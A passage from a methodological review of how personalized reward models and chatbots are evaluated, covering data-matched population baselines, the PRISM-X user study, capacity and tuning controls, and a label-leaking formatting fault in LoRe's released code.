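| P-GenRM, real users | 2.1 to 5.5 | Population model | Yes, plus reasoning written by o3 | Same base model, far more computation per judgement | Partly, with similar users |
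| User vectors, Dong and colleagues | 4, 14 and 37 | Population model | Yes | Same base model, small additions | No |

Papers now commonly train the baseline and the personalized model on the same comparisons, and most personalized models add few parameters relative to the underlying language model. A proper user swap is the control these papers most often omit.

### How accurate models are without user information

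Benchmarks for personalization have the same problem as the models. If a model can score well on a benchmark without knowing the user, its accuracy is weak evidence of personalization.

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to build a benchmark in which general quality would not reveal which answer suited the user. It has 2,830 questions, each from a different user, with criteria for a satisfying answer drawn from the user's own account of what they needed. For each question, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to meet the criteria and another to avoid meeting them. A reward model should score the first answer higher.

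Without any user profile, Gemini 3 Flash was right 72 to 76% of the time, depending on the subject, and several specialized reward models reached 70 to 75% on at least one subject. When Gemini was also given the user's criteria, it was right 98 to 99% of the time. Gemini therefore achieved about half of this improvement over guessing without any information about the user.

Ma and colleagues attribute this to an overlap between personal criteria and what people generally want. In their example, a user with a problem at work wants advice on communicating with a supervisor. One answer encourages the user to start a structured conversation, and the other drifts into technical matters. Most people would prefer the first. Ma and colleagues take the remaining 20-odd points to be genuinely personal.

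Their data support the first half of this explanation and suggest that the overlap is larger than intended. Human raters scored every answer from 1 to 5. As planned, the rejected answers scored much lower on the user's criteria, at about 1.5 against 4.9 for the chosen answers. But they also scored 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on accuracy, relevance and helpfulness in all three subject areas. The largest difference was in helpfulness on questions about society and culture, where the chosen answers scored 4.97 and the rejected ones 4.30. One would expect this if a model has to answer a question while avoiding what the person asking most needed to hear.

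Writing style could also reveal the right answer. A simple classifier that saw only how often each answer used words like "the" and "of" picked the right one 61 to 65% of the time, after training on other pairs from the benchmark. Ma and colleagues consider this too low to matter, though some of the reward models score about the same. Their paraphrasing test is better evidence that style matters little. They had another language model reword every answer, and the accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 points, so the reward models seem to respond to what the answers contain. But a more helpful answer is still more helpful after paraphrasing, so this test doesn't separate general quality from personal fit.

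The second half of the explanation is harder to accept, because the criteria that raised Gemini to 98% were the instructions used to write the preferred answer. They are closer to an answer key than to knowledge of the user. Someone who knew the user well might not guess them, and a good model might guess some of them from the question alone. The 20-odd points are therefore an upper limit on what a user's history could add.

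Actual histories added much less. Putting them directly into the prompt made general reward models less accurate. A separate model trained to predict the criteria from the question and the history restored the lost accuracy, and often raised it above the level without a profile, but Ma and colleagues didn't compare this model with one that saw only the question. They also trained five kinds of reward model on Chatbot Arena data, with and without a summary of the user. The summary helped in 12 of 15 cases with an 8-billion-parameter base, and in 5 of 15 with a 3-billion-parameter base. Some of the versions without the summary still received other information about the user, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. GPO's version without the summary received no such information, and adding the summary raised GPO's accuracy by an average of 1.5 points across both sizes and all three subjects.

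Explicit descriptions of the user seem to help more than histories do. In *PersonaFeedback*, Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) collected 8,298 pairs of answers for 200 constructed personas, and human evaluators chose the more fitting and helpful answer in each pair. Models given the written persona did much better than models given no information about the user. Models given relevant items retrieved from the persona's past did no better than those given no information. The written personas had an advantage because a language model had used them to write many of the answers.

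An explicit description helps less with real people. In a preliminary test on a sample of PRISM, Zhang and colleagues varied the information o3 received about the participant and kept the rest of the judging task the same. The model was right 62.4% of the time with no user information, 63.2% with the participant's self-description, and 64.2% with the participant's own account of how an AI should behave. Adding an inferred persona and the participant's ratings of what matters in an answer raised this to 66.2%. The 3.8-point gain over no user information is a direct estimate of how much a strong judge benefits from being told what a person wants, because training was the same in every condition.

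### A judge with and without the persona

The clearest test of a persona prompt comes from personalized text generation, so it applies to reward models by analogy. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) had a language model write 64 explanations of why a product or place would suit a given user, with that user's profile in the prompt. Different selectors then picked the best of the 64. The score was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the chosen text's wording appears in the same order in a text the user wrote.

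One selector, SynthesizeMe, used Llama 3.1 8B as a judge that read the user's persona and compared the explanations in a knockout tournament. Another was a generic judge without the persona. The persona judge scored 0.196 on Amazon data and the generic judge scored 0.203. On Yelp the scores were 0.169 and 0.168, and on Google reviews both rounded to 0.138. The persona judge achieved 1 to 2% of the improvement available from always picking the best explanation.

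Trained selectors did much better, and the researchers ran the controls that most reward-model papers lack. They compared VPL, PAL, PReF and LoRe with their own small ranking model, giving all five the same inputs and about 2.8 million parameters each. Their ranker scored 0.264 on Amazon and VPL scored 0.263. They then gave every user another user's fitted parameters or history. No trained method's score changed by more than 0.0008, including that of their own ranker, which they describe as personalized. Their ranker beat the generic judge by 0.061 on Amazon, so at most about 1% of that advantage depended on having the right user's data.

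Ma, Zhang and Zhao point out that the user's profile had already shaped all 64 explanations, leaving few personal differences for the selectors to detect. Likewise, a reward model that ranks responses from an already personalized language model could improve those responses considerably while adding almost no personalization.

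## Training a population model on the same data

A data-matched baseline is a population model trained on the same comparisons as the personalized model, but without information about who made them. If the personalized model still does better, in-domain training can't be the reason, because both models had it.

### Building the baseline

To train the population model, researchers keep the same pretrained model, loss function, comparisons and number of passes through the data, but leave out the user field. A convenient way to do this is to run the personalized model's training code with every comparison assigned to one imaginary user. Li and colleagues include this as a special case of their method, in which all users share one embedding. If both models use the same code, a formatting error like the one in LoRe's data preparation would inflate the accuracy of both instead of only one.

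Judgements that contradict each other should stay in the data. If two people disagreed about the same pair of responses, the population model needs both judgements to learn how opinion splits.

Before being tested on a new user, a personalized model often adapts to that person using 10 or 20 of their comparisons. Those comparisons also contain general information, for instance about subjects that never came up among the training users. A strictly matched population model would train on them too, pooled across all the new users. Otherwise, some of the utility gap may come from the extra data.

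User information can also remain in the text after the user field is removed. A written profile in the prompt has to be deleted too, but earlier conversation turns are harder to handle. In PRISM, each conversation continues with the model whose opening answer the participant rated highest, so if a reward model is given the whole conversation, its input includes an answer that participant liked. The personalized and population models should get the same turns, because removing them only from the population model would weaken it for a reason unrelated to user conditioning.

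An off-the-shelf baseline controls for none of this. In *Learning to Reason for Multi-Step Retrieval of Personal Context*, Amirizaniani, Salemi and Zamani (2026) study personalized question answering, where models write answers instead of scoring them. They used reinforcement learning to train a model that searches a user's past questions before it answers. A judge model scored how well each answer covered what the user wanted to know, from 0 to 1. With a 3-billion-parameter base model, the trained system scored 0.48, and a model that answered without user information scored 0.34. But the training rewarded answers using the same scoring method and judge as the test, so a model trained that way on the questions alone might also have improved a good deal. They don't report such a model. A simpler system that retrieved items from the user's history and added them to the prompt scored only 0.36.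 With another base model, it scored slightly below the version without user information.

### How *PRISM-X* trained its models

*PRISM-X* is the most direct test of a data-matched baseline with real people. Its researchers invited PRISM's participants back about two years after the original study, and 530 of them, from 52 countries, talked to four models without knowing which was which:

- a generic model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, as its developer Meta released it
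- a pooled model, which is the same Llama model fine-tuned on the comparisons of all PRISM participants
- a personalized model, fine-tuned on the same comparisons with a set of learned vectors for each participant
- a prompted model, which received a description of the participant in its instructions but no further training.

The pooled model was trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a language model from comparisons without first training a separate reward model. It gives each response a score based on how much more likely the response has become during training:

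s(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model writes response y to prompt x, π₀ is the same probability before training, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. If a person preferred response a to response b, the loss for that comparison is:

−log σ(s(x, a) − s(x, b))

This is the Bradley–Terry model with s as the score. A model trained with DPO therefore also defines a reward model, although *PRISM-X* used it only to generate responses.

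The personalized model used P-DPO, the version of DPO that Li and colleagues developed for their user embeddings. Its loss has two terms:

−α log σ(s_u(x, a) − s_u(x, b)) − (1 − α) log σ(s₀(x, a) − s₀(x, b))

The score s_u uses the vectors of the user who made the comparison, and s₀ uses a generic set that is the same for everyone, so the second term is ordinary pooled training. It trains a generic set of vectors that the model can use for people who are not in the training data, and it encourages the common weights to capture preferences that most users share. In *PRISM-X*, α was 0.5, so half the weight of the personalized model's loss was on learning what people like in general.

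Each user's vectors take the place of ten words at the start of the input. The model builds them by mixing ten shared sets of vectors, so only the ten mixing weights are specific to that user. Otherwise, the two fine-tuned models used the same base model, learning rate and batch size, and each made a single pass through the data. The match isn't perfect, because P-DPO processes every comparison twice, with a different set of vectors each time, and a learning rate that suits one model may not be best for the other.

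### What the participants preferred

Each participant went through four rounds. They could talk about anything in one round, and the other three were about their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. In each round, they wrote an opening message, saw a response from each of four models and picked a favorite. Then they talked to all four side by side for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100, and stated how much they would hypothetically pay for a weekly subscription, up to $10.

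In the opening choice, participants picked the personalized model 31.8% of the time, the pooled model 28.5%, the generic model 22.0% and the prompted model 17.7%. After the conversations, they rated the personalized model 5.78 points and the pooled model 4.33 points above the generic one. The difference between the two fine-tuned models, calculated before rounding, was 1.46 points.

The next table gives the results and the surviving share, which here is the personalized model's lead over the pooled model divided by its lead over the generic model. Choices and rankings are in log-odds, so differences between models can be added. The p-values come from *PRISM-X* and are corrected for multiple tests.

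| Measure | Personalized over generic | Pooled over generic | Personalized over pooled | Corrected p | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening choice | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.054 | 30% |
| Ranked first after conversation | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 11% |
| Full ranking | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.075 | 21% |
| Preference rating | 5.78 | 4.33 | 1.46 | 0.035 | 25% |
| Rating of how engaging the model was | 7.69 | 5.93 | 1.77 | 0.018 | 23% |
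| Weekly payment | $0.43 | $0.33 | $0.10 | 0.052 | 22% |

On most measures, between a fifth and a third of the improvement depended on the user vectors. Participants would have got the rest from a model with no information about who they were.

These shares are imprecise, because the 95% confidence interval for the 1.46-point difference runs from about 0.1 to 2.8 points, or 2% to 48% of the 5.78-point gain. The correction for multiple tests is also lenient. Each set of tests includes comparisons with the prompted model, which were all highly significant and make it easier for the other comparisons to reach significance. Applying the same correction only to the comparisons between the personalized and pooled models gives a p-value of 0.31 for first ranks and 0.06 for opening choices, ratings and payments. Still, the personalized model did better on all four measures, so a small real advantage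 seems more likely than none.

Participants also rated how likely it was that each model knew their preferences. Compared with the generic model, the personalized model scored 7.0 points higher and the pooled model scored 5.5 points higher. The pooled model had no user information, so almost 80% of the increase in apparent personalization occurred without any. People can't easily tell a response that suits them personally from one that suits most people, so asking users whether a model feels personalized can't replace a population baseline.

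### Technical failures

About 7% of the conversations contained an error message in place of a response, usually because no processor was available. The pooled model failed more often than the others. Participants rated a model about 56 points lower when it failed on the first turn, so the failures could easily create a difference in ratings between two models of similar quality.

The 1.46-point difference comes from a statistical model that adjusts for these errors. *PRISM-X* also reports ratings under other ways of handling them, from which the difference can be worked out:

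| Treatment of errors | Personalized over generic | Personalized over pooled | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 6.30 | 4.04 | 64% |
| Adjustment for first-turn and later errors | 5.78 | 1.46 | 25% |
| Affected conversations removed | 6.23 | 0.90 | 14% |
| Affected rounds removed | 6.23 | 0.68 | 11% |
| Affected participants removed | 6.20 | 0.41 | 7% |

The gain over the generic model hardly changes, but the part that depends on the user shrinks from 4 points to less than half a point. The standard error of the difference is about 0.7 points in the main analysis, so none of the last three figures is clearly above zero. Opening choices are more stable, and removing the affected rounds or participants leaves a share of 30% or slightly more. The evidence for a personal benefit is therefore stronger for the first response than for the whole conversation.

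### Response length and other things most people like

Fine-tuning made the responses longer. First responses averaged 306 characters for the generic model and about 355 for the fine-tuned models, although all had instructions to write around 50 words. Each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds that a participant chose a response by 1.57.

After adjustment for length, the personalized model still had an advantage over the generic one. Its odds of winning the opening choice fell from 1.46 to 1.14 times the generic model's, and its ratings lead fell from 5.78 to 3.26 points. *PRISM-X* takes the remaining advantage as a sign that adapting to individuals brings benefits beyond longer text. But a comparison with the generic model can't show that, because the personalized model also had all of the pooled training. The pooled model still led the generic one by 2.54 points in ratings after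 the same adjustment, and its odds of ranking first matched the personalized model's, at 1.19 times the generic model's.

The difference between the two fine-tuned models is more informative. Length explains almost none of this difference in the opening choice, where it is 0.11 in log-odds both before and after adjusting for length. In the ratings, the adjustment reduces it from 1.46 to 0.72 points, but this may remove part of a real effect, because people have longer conversations with a model they like.

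After adjustment for length, the personal share of the gain over the generic model is 22% for ratings, about zero for first ranks and about 85% for opening choices. The share for opening choices is high because the pooled model's advantage over the generic one almost disappeared, while the personal part stayed as small as before.

General traits other than length also changed. A language model scored the conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits, and the fine-tuned models scored about half a point higher on sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement), on behaving like a friend and on giving specific answers. All three traits predicted higher ratings at a given length. The personalized model had the highest average on each, so some of its small lead over the pooled model may have come from doing slightly more of what most people reward. Testing this would require giving participants a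 model with someone else's vectors, which *PRISM-X* did not do.

### User information hidden in the prompts

The pooled model can also use the information about users that PRISM's prompts contain, as described earlier. For a given prompt x, a population model learns an average over the people likely to ask it:

P(a preferred to b | x) = Σ_u P(u | x) · P(a preferred to b | x, u)

If everyone is equally likely to write x, this is the average preference of all users. If only one kind of person writes x, it is that kind of person's preference.

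Suppose half of all users want a chatbot to take sides on political questions and half want it to stay neutral. If the questions give no information about which users want what, a population model is right 50% of the time and a perfect personalized model 100%, a utility gap of 50 points. If 80% of the people who ask about a particular subject want neutrality, the population model can be right 80% of the time on that subject, and the gap falls to 20 points. Users' preferences are as personal as before, but the population model can now partly predict them from the subject.

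A data-matched baseline is therefore hard to beat. The utility gap measures only what user conditioning adds beyond the prompt, so it understates how much users differ. *PRISM-X* suggests that its personalized model may have gained so little for this reason, because the pooled model may already have partly adapted to participants if they returned to the subjects they had discussed two years earlier.

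PRISM had no category for emotional wellbeing, so the round on that subject is a rough check on whether the pooled model relied on participants returning to familiar subjects. If it did, it should have fallen further behind in that round. The personalized model's lead in ratings was 1.6 points there and 1.4 points in the other three rounds together, which shows no sign of this. But the lead in a single round has a margin of error of about 2.6 points either way, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed. The largest lead, 2.7 points, came in the round on controversial subjects, and there was none when participants could talk about anything. This order is consistent with personalization helping most where people disagree, but the differences between rounds are not statistically significant.

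### Why prompting did worse than the generic model

The prompted model tests user information without extra training. *PRISM-X* randomly assigned participants to one of four versions, each combining a Llama model of 8 or 70 billion parameters with a shorter or longer description of the participant. The shorter description listed demographic facts such as age, gender and employment. The longer one added the participant's statement of how an AI should behave and a profile that GPT-4o wrote from their PRISM conversations and choices.

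Participants rated the prompted model 3.6 points below the generic one, and none of the four versions matched the personalized model. Much of the deficit arose because the prompted model's first responses were the shortest, averaging 262 characters. After adjustment for length, it did about as well as the generic model in choices and rankings, though its ratings were still 2 points lower. So the descriptions didn't help, and they did no clear harm beyond shortening the responses.

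*PRISM-X* used small open models and did not optimize the prompts, so its results are weak evidence about the best commercial systems. They do show that a personalized model can beat a prompted one by a wide margin mostly because of training that does not depend on the user. Compared with the prompted model, the personalized model scored 9.4 points higher and the pooled model 7.9 points higher.

### How far the result applies to reward models

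*PRISM-X* compared models that write responses, so a lead of 1.46 rating points can't be converted into a reward model's pairwise accuracy. The user vectors may also be more useful for judging responses than for writing them. A model might correctly predict which of two very different answers a person would prefer but be unable to write noticeably different answers of about 50 words for different people.

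The age of the data could also make the personal share too low. The models were trained on judgements from 2023, and participants tested them in September 2025. Over that time, the proportion of participants who used a language model every day rose from 5% to 32%. Their stated preferences changed less. In 2025, 92% agreed that what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave still represented their preferences, although almost half edited it when invited to. Outdated vectors are therefore probably not the main reason for the small difference. The limited number of comparisons per person and the similarity of PRISM's original responses may matter more.

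### People and model judges disagree about personalized responses

Many studies replace participants with a language model that simulates the user. *PRISM-X* tested this by giving GPT-4o each participant's demographics, self-description and stated preferences, and asking it to rank the four conversations that the participant had ranked. GPT-4o picked the participant's favorite 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Participants' own ratings matched their first choice 69% of the time.

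In aggregate, the simulated rankings closely matched the human ones, but they placed the pooled model above the personalized one, reversing the comparison that determines the surviving share. In a second version, GPT-4o held its own conversations with the models before ranking them. It reproduced the human order but identified the participant's favorite only 32% of the time. List order also strongly affected its rankings, with the first model listed ranked best in 45% of cases and the last in 7%. Randomizing the order keeps this bias from favoring any one model on average, but a judge this noisy is poorly suited to detecting a small personal benefit.

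Model judges can also overstate the benefit of personalization. Zhang, Liu and August (2026) found this in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, where they compared responses from five recent language models, each with and without information about the user. They extracted facts and preferences from real chatbot conversations and kept only those that at least two of their three annotators considered relevant to the question. For each relevant fact, the annotators rated their preference between the generic and personalized responses on a scale from 1 to 5, with 3 as neutral.

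In 54.6% of cases, the annotators judged the personalized response no better than the generic one. Their average rating was 3.18, slightly favoring personalization. When the same five models acted as judges, their average ratings ranged from 3.41 to 4.02, favoring personalization by roughly two to six times as much.

Some of the models seem to have rewarded the appearance of personalization. Several open models gave higher scores to responses that mentioned a fact about the user, for example by opening with the user's interest in machine learning. The annotators' ratings hardly depended on whether a response did this. Models that mentioned user facts more often in their own responses also tended to reward such mentions more when judging, but this pattern is tentative because it is based on only five models.

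Correlations between the model judges' ratings and the human averages ranged from 0.11 to 0.38. Small reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained on the human ratings reached only about 0.3. The annotators' ratings correlated with one another at only 0.33, so much of the disagreement may come from the human judgements. The annotators were also rating on behalf of strangers, and the actual users might have valued the personalized responses more. The model judges' higher average scores are harder to explain by noise, because random disagreement would not shift all five judges' averages in the same direction.

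A data-matched baseline doesn't protect against bias in the judge. If the judge gives extra credit for mentioning the user, a personalized model can beat a perfectly matched population model without producing any responses its users would prefer.

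## Matching capacity, tuning and input format

A population model trained on the same comparisons as a personalized model can still lose to it for reasons unrelated to users. For example, Eldagla and colleagues' model has a shared part that scores a response by multiplying its embedding by one vector of 4,096 numbers. On its own, this part picked the preferred response 70.5% of the time on Community Alignment and 63.3% on PRISM. When they used logistic regression to fit a single vector of the same length to the training pairs, it reached only 64.9% and 57.6%.

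Both vectors are population models of the same form and size, so the difference of more than 5 points must come from how they were fitted. The penalties, the stopping rule or the per-user terms used during training could each explain it. A researcher who used the logistic regression as the baseline would have credited those points to personalization, even though removing the per-user terms from the full model made no measurable difference.

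### Counting parameters

Suppose a model like LoRe has 1,000 users, each with 8 weights on a shared basis of 8 directions, and each direction is a list of 4,096 numbers. The basis has 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 parameters and the user weights add 8 × 1,000 = 8,000, for a total of 40,768. The linear population model that Bose and colleagues used as a baseline has 4,096, about a tenth as many. The shared basis contains about four fifths of the personalized model's parameters, so most of its extra parameters are not specific to individual users.

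The table compares these two models with four possible controls.

| Model | Basis or network | Mixing weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear population model | 4,096 | 0 | 4,096 |
| Personalized model, 1,000 users | 32,768 | 8,000 | 40,768 |
| One set of weights for all users | 32,768 | 8 | 32,776 |
| 1,000 invented users | 32,768 | 8,000 | 40,768 |
| Weights computed from the prompt | 32,768 | 8,208 | 40,976 |
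| Small neural network | 40,980 | 0 | 40,980 |

The personalized model isn't always the larger one. Chen et al. report in *PAL* that their method beat the previous best on TL;DR with a hundredth as many parameters. The number of parameters per user can also be a misleading measure of capacity. In *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) studied personalized classification, rating prediction and text generation rather than reward models. Their method learns eight parameters for each new user, and on all 12 measures it beat a method that learns 4.19 million. But it also has a large set of components shared by all users, which may explain some of its advantage.

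### One set of weights for everyone

The simplest control, the single imaginary user of the previous section, gives all 1,000 users the same eight weights and trains the rest of the model as before. It keeps the code, loss function and shared basis, and has only 7,992 fewer parameters.

For a linear model, though, the control matches the personalized model in parameter count but not in capacity. Fixed weights reduce its eight directions to one, so its 32,776 parameters can represent only what the 4,096-parameter baseline can.

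The control works better when the user's vector feeds into a neural network, as in VPL. If every user has the same vector, the network still has all its layers and can still learn complicated functions of the response. Researchers can build a similar control for a judge that reads a user's past comparisons by giving it the same comparisons for every user. The prompt stays the same length, and the judge still benefits from seeing solved examples.

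Another option for the linear case is a small neural network that gives each response the same score for every user. With ten hidden units, it has 40,980 parameters, within 1% of the personalized model's count. It can also represent nonlinear functions that a LoRe-style model can't represent for any user. If the network has trained well and the personalized model still performs better, extra capacity is unlikely to be the reason.

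Ma and colleagues gave the personalized methods equal parameter budgets in their study of personalized product explanations, which made those methods comparable with one another. The comparison doesn't show whether an equally large population model would have done as well.

### Invented users

A closer match uses the same personalized model but randomly assigns all the comparisons to 1,000 made-up identifiers, giving each identifier as many comparisons as one of the real users had. Held-out comparisons also get random identifiers. The number of parameters and the amount of data per identifier stay the same, but each identifier's comparisons now come from many people, so its eight weights can capture only the population's average preference plus noise.

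This control can therefore score lower than a good population model, because fitting 1,000 sets of weights to noise can lower accuracy. In the earlier hypothetical example, the personalized model scored 66.5% and the population model 65.0%. If the model with invented users scored 64.0%, the personalized model would lead it by 2.5 points but have a utility gap of only 1.5 points. The 2.5-point lead measures the value of keeping each person's comparisons together when the model fits per-user weights either way. A developer deciding whether to fit those weights at all needs the utility gap.

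Reassigning comparisons must split up each user's data. If researchers only swap user identifiers one for one, each person's comparisons stay together under a new identifier and the model learns the same thing as before, as Zheng and colleagues point out. Romanova and colleagues saw something similar in news categorization. They trained a model in which each user always had the history of one particular other user, and it reached 78.9%, compared with 79.4% for a model trained on the correct histories. The borrowed history may still have identified the user.

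Randomly assigning comparisons to invented users also splits up each real user's topics, language and writing style, so a model that does better with real users than with invented ones hasn't necessarily learned their preferences. In PRISM, a participant's ratings of four answers can produce six comparisons, which are far from independent. If these are split among different invented users, each invented user ends up with more varied evidence than a real one. Assigning all the comparisons from a conversation turn to the same invented user avoids this.

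Published uses of the idea are rare, and the two closest don't involve reward models. Sui and colleagues trained an adapter (a set of changes to a language model's weights) for each user to see how much the adapters had in common. The 32 main directions of change from one group of users captured 54 to 68% of the changes in other users' adapters, measured by squared size, depending on the task. They then randomly assigned the training examples to pseudo-users, keeping the group sizes and training settings the same, and extracted directions again. The new directions captured 14 to 21 percentage points less.

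Invented users therefore reproduced at least 60% of the overlap between real users' adapters, and that part presumably comes from the task. The rest comes from something that one person's examples share, which could be their subject matter as easily as the person's taste. Sui and colleagues also measured changes in weights here, which are weak evidence about accuracy.

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) measured how well a model predicted which online comments each of 5,002 annotators would call toxic. The model had a separate output layer for each annotator, and the researchers added a layer for each demographic group. To separate the effect of the demographic information from that of the added parameters, they also trained the model with annotators shuffled among groups of the same relative sizes.

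For annotators aged 18 to 24, the group layers raised the average F1 score, which weights toxic and non-toxic comments equally, from 59.4 to 60.4. With random groups, it rose to 60.5. No difference was statistically significant for this or any other group. But without the random groups, a paper could have presented the one-point rise as a benefit of knowing annotators' ages.

### Weights that depend on the content

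A control can also use the same parameter budget to adapt to the content instead of the user. In the LoRe-style example, a small network could reduce the prompt's embedding to two numbers and turn these into eight weights, which takes 2 × 4,096 + 2 × 8 = 8,208 parameters. The model might then weight accuracy more for medical questions and tone more for emotional ones, but it would do so in the same way for every user.

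This control still mixes several scores, so it tests whether flexible weights help regardless of who the user is. It is less neutral than a control with invented users, because the content may be more useful than the user's identity or harder to learn from. Prompts also contain some information about the people who write them, so a network that reads the prompt may partly adapt to the user.

Zheng and colleagues matched capacity in an audit of short-video recommender systems that give each user personal weights for different kinds of information about a video, such as its images and text. Their main baseline learns one set of weights for all users. They added a control that computes the weights from the video, using a network with as many parameters as the meta-weight network, one of the personalized methods, devotes to the user.

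The table gives differences in pairwise accuracy, which here means the share of video pairs ranked correctly for a user. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Dataset | Content-based minus single set of weights | Personalized minus single set of weights | Personalized minus content-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua ShortVideo | −2.84 | −0.17 | 2.67 |
| KuaiRand-27K | −0.23 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
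| MicroLens-100K | −3.75 | −0.91 | 2.84 |

The content-based control lost 2.84 and 3.75 points on two datasets. On KuaiRand, the 0.23-point loss was not statistically significant, but the control did much worse on other measures, and its recall (the share of relevant videos that reach the top 20) fell by 16.8 points. On Tsinghua ShortVideo and MicroLens, its pairwise accuracy was slightly below that of a model that ignored the images, text and other content.

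The personalized method beat this capacity-matched control on all three datasets, by up to 2.8 points. Compared with the much smaller single set of weights, it scored lower on two datasets and 0.3 points higher on the third. If Zheng and colleagues had used only the capacity-matched control, they would have found that personalization helped on all three datasets.

### Whether a badly trained control is fair

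Zheng and colleagues conclude that the single set of weights is close to optimal because extra capacity made the results worse, but their result doesn't establish this. The content-based network could have come close to the simpler baseline by giving every video the same weights. It didn't because of a problem with training or generalization, so another use of the parameters might still have helped. They also used one learning rate and 15 passes through the data for every model without tuning any of them separately, and identical settings can suit one model better than another. Elsewhere in the paper, they more cautiously call the content-based control a poor model and say its collapse is not evidence for personalization.

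If a capacity-matched control performs as well as the personalized model, the gain doesn't require user information, even if the researchers trained the control poorly. But a worse result from the control means little unless they show that they trained it properly.

Training accuracy helps diagnose the problem. A larger model that contains the smaller one as a special case should fit the training comparisons at least as well. If it fits them worse, the optimization has failed, and researchers can change the learning rate or start from the smaller model's solution. If it fits them better but does worse on held-out comparisons, it is overfitting and needs stronger penalties or earlier stopping. Some controls cannot be fixed. Romanova and colleagues abandoned a negative control that gave user histories to a model that had never trained with any, because the model ran category names together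 and produced no valid answers.

When a control still loses after such repairs, researchers should compute the utility gap against the best available population model, whatever its size. They need to choose that model on validation data, because choosing it on the test set would bias the comparison in favor of the population model.

### Tuning can matter more than size

Eldagla and colleagues compared LoRe with their own model, Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD), in a way that separates the effects of tuning from those of size unusually well. They fitted both models to data from 200 Community Alignment users, with basis sizes from 1 to 20 directions.

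LoRe almost memorized its training pairs and was six points less accurate than RBD on held-out ones. With 8 directions and 200 users, its basis and user weights have 34,368 parameters, more than the roughly 27,000 training comparisons, so it had ample capacity to memorize them. With a single direction, LoRe scored 0.4 points below the pretrained reward model that both methods build on. With five or more, it scored 3.2 points below. RBD stayed about 3 points above the pretrained model at every size. Extra capacity therefore hurt LoRe, which is weakly regularized, and made little difference to RBD.

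But the two models didn't get equal tuning. Eldagla and colleagues used 33 runs to choose RBD's learning rate and two penalties. For LoRe, they ran the released code with its penalty switched off, as in the published objective. They describe this as the most favorable setting for LoRe, because the penalty pulls its basis towards the pretrained reward model. But the pretrained model was three points more accurate than LoRe, so a stronger pull towards it might have helped. Some of the six-point difference between LoRe and RBD may therefore come from tuning rather than the method.

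A personalized model chosen from dozens of runs with different starting values could beat a baseline trained once just because it had more attempts. Eldagla and colleagues found that changing only the random starting values moved RBD's validation accuracy by about 3 points either way, while neighboring penalty settings differed by about 0.1 points. If those 3 points are a standard deviation, the best of 33 equally good settings would beat the average by about 6 points on the validation data. They avoided this problem by starting every setting from the same values.

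Bose and colleagues chose the size of LoRe's basis by cross-validation, from 2 to 50 directions. They ran VPL with its original settings, which its developers had chosen for other data, and changed only the number of prototypes in PAL. Ma and colleagues gave the personalized methods equal parameter budgets but used the official default configurations. Neither comparison shows how the competing methods would perform with the same tuning effort. Zheng and colleagues cite an earlier audit of recommender systems in which properly tuned simple baselines beat 11 of 12 neural methods.

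Differences in training can look like differences in how much a model uses information about the user. Replacing the users' histories hardly affected one of Romanova and colleagues' smaller language models, a 0.5-billion-parameter model, which made it seem that small models don't use the histories. But they had trained it for less time and at a higher learning rate than the 3-billion-parameter model. When they trained both models the same way, replacing the histories affected the small one too.

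Tuning parity means searching equally hard for both models' settings, even if the final settings differ. The population model should get as many tuning runs as the personalized one, on the same validation data, and its search should include strong penalties. A personalized model usually has more settings to tune, such as a separate penalty on the per-user terms, so the population model can use the spare runs to search its settings more finely.

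### When the format reveals the answer

The formatting fault in LoRe's released code, described earlier, shows that a difference in input format can outweigh every other effect. The brackets and quotation marks around the rejected responses inflated held-out accuracy from about 59% to about 98%. They also made LoRe's basis directions collapse into a single direction that detected the punctuation, so the model no longer represented the different tastes it was designed to capture. In 151 of 12,999 turns, there was no rejected response, and the model received an empty pair of brackets. Eldagla and colleagues discarded those turns.

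Eldagla and colleagues found a second fault in LoRe's reference point. The code was supposed to extract the part of the pretrained model that turns an embedding into a score. Instead, it loaded the model without that part and took a column from an unrelated internal layer. This affected both the direction LoRe's penalty pulled towards and the pretrained baseline they compared LoRe with, so they corrected it as well.

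It is unclear how much these faults contributed to LoRe's published results. The 98% comes from running the released code. Bose and colleagues' paper reports 71.0% on PRISM, compared with 62.5% for a linear population model and 58.0% for the pretrained model. A single direction is enough to detect brackets, so the linear population model should also have reached about 98% if it had trained on the faulty data. In Rezk and colleagues' independent rerun, LoRe scored 8 points below the population model instead of 8.5 points above it.

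As a routine check, researchers can assign the labels "preferred" and "rejected" at random in the raw data, then run the whole pipeline, including formatting, training and testing. No model can predict random labels unless the formatting reveals them, so held-out accuracy should be close to 50% (about 47 to 53% with 1,000 independent comparisons). With LoRe's faulty code, accuracy would have been close to 98%, because the code would have put brackets around whichever response was labeled "rejected".

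The labels have to be randomized before the formatting, because flipping them afterwards breaks the link between the brackets and the label that the check needs to find. In a similar test run for another purpose, Eldagla and colleagues flipped labels at random after computing the embeddings and got 50.6% on PRISM and 49.8% on Community Alignment. Their data were already clean by then, but the faulty data would also have passed this test.

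An even easier check needs only one example. Researchers pass the same response through the code twice, once as preferred and once as rejected, and any difference between the two texts that reach the model is a fault.

Output formats need the same care when a model answers in words. Romanova and colleagues compared two ways of feeding a user's history into a language model. Before they had checked it, their program for reading the answers lowered one version's measured accuracy by 4.5 points and left the other's unchanged. That is almost twice the 2.3 points that the right user's history added in the same study. They now count an answer as valid only if it exactly matches a category name, and they report the share of valid answers alongside accuracy.

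## Removing the per-user term and checking that it could have been found

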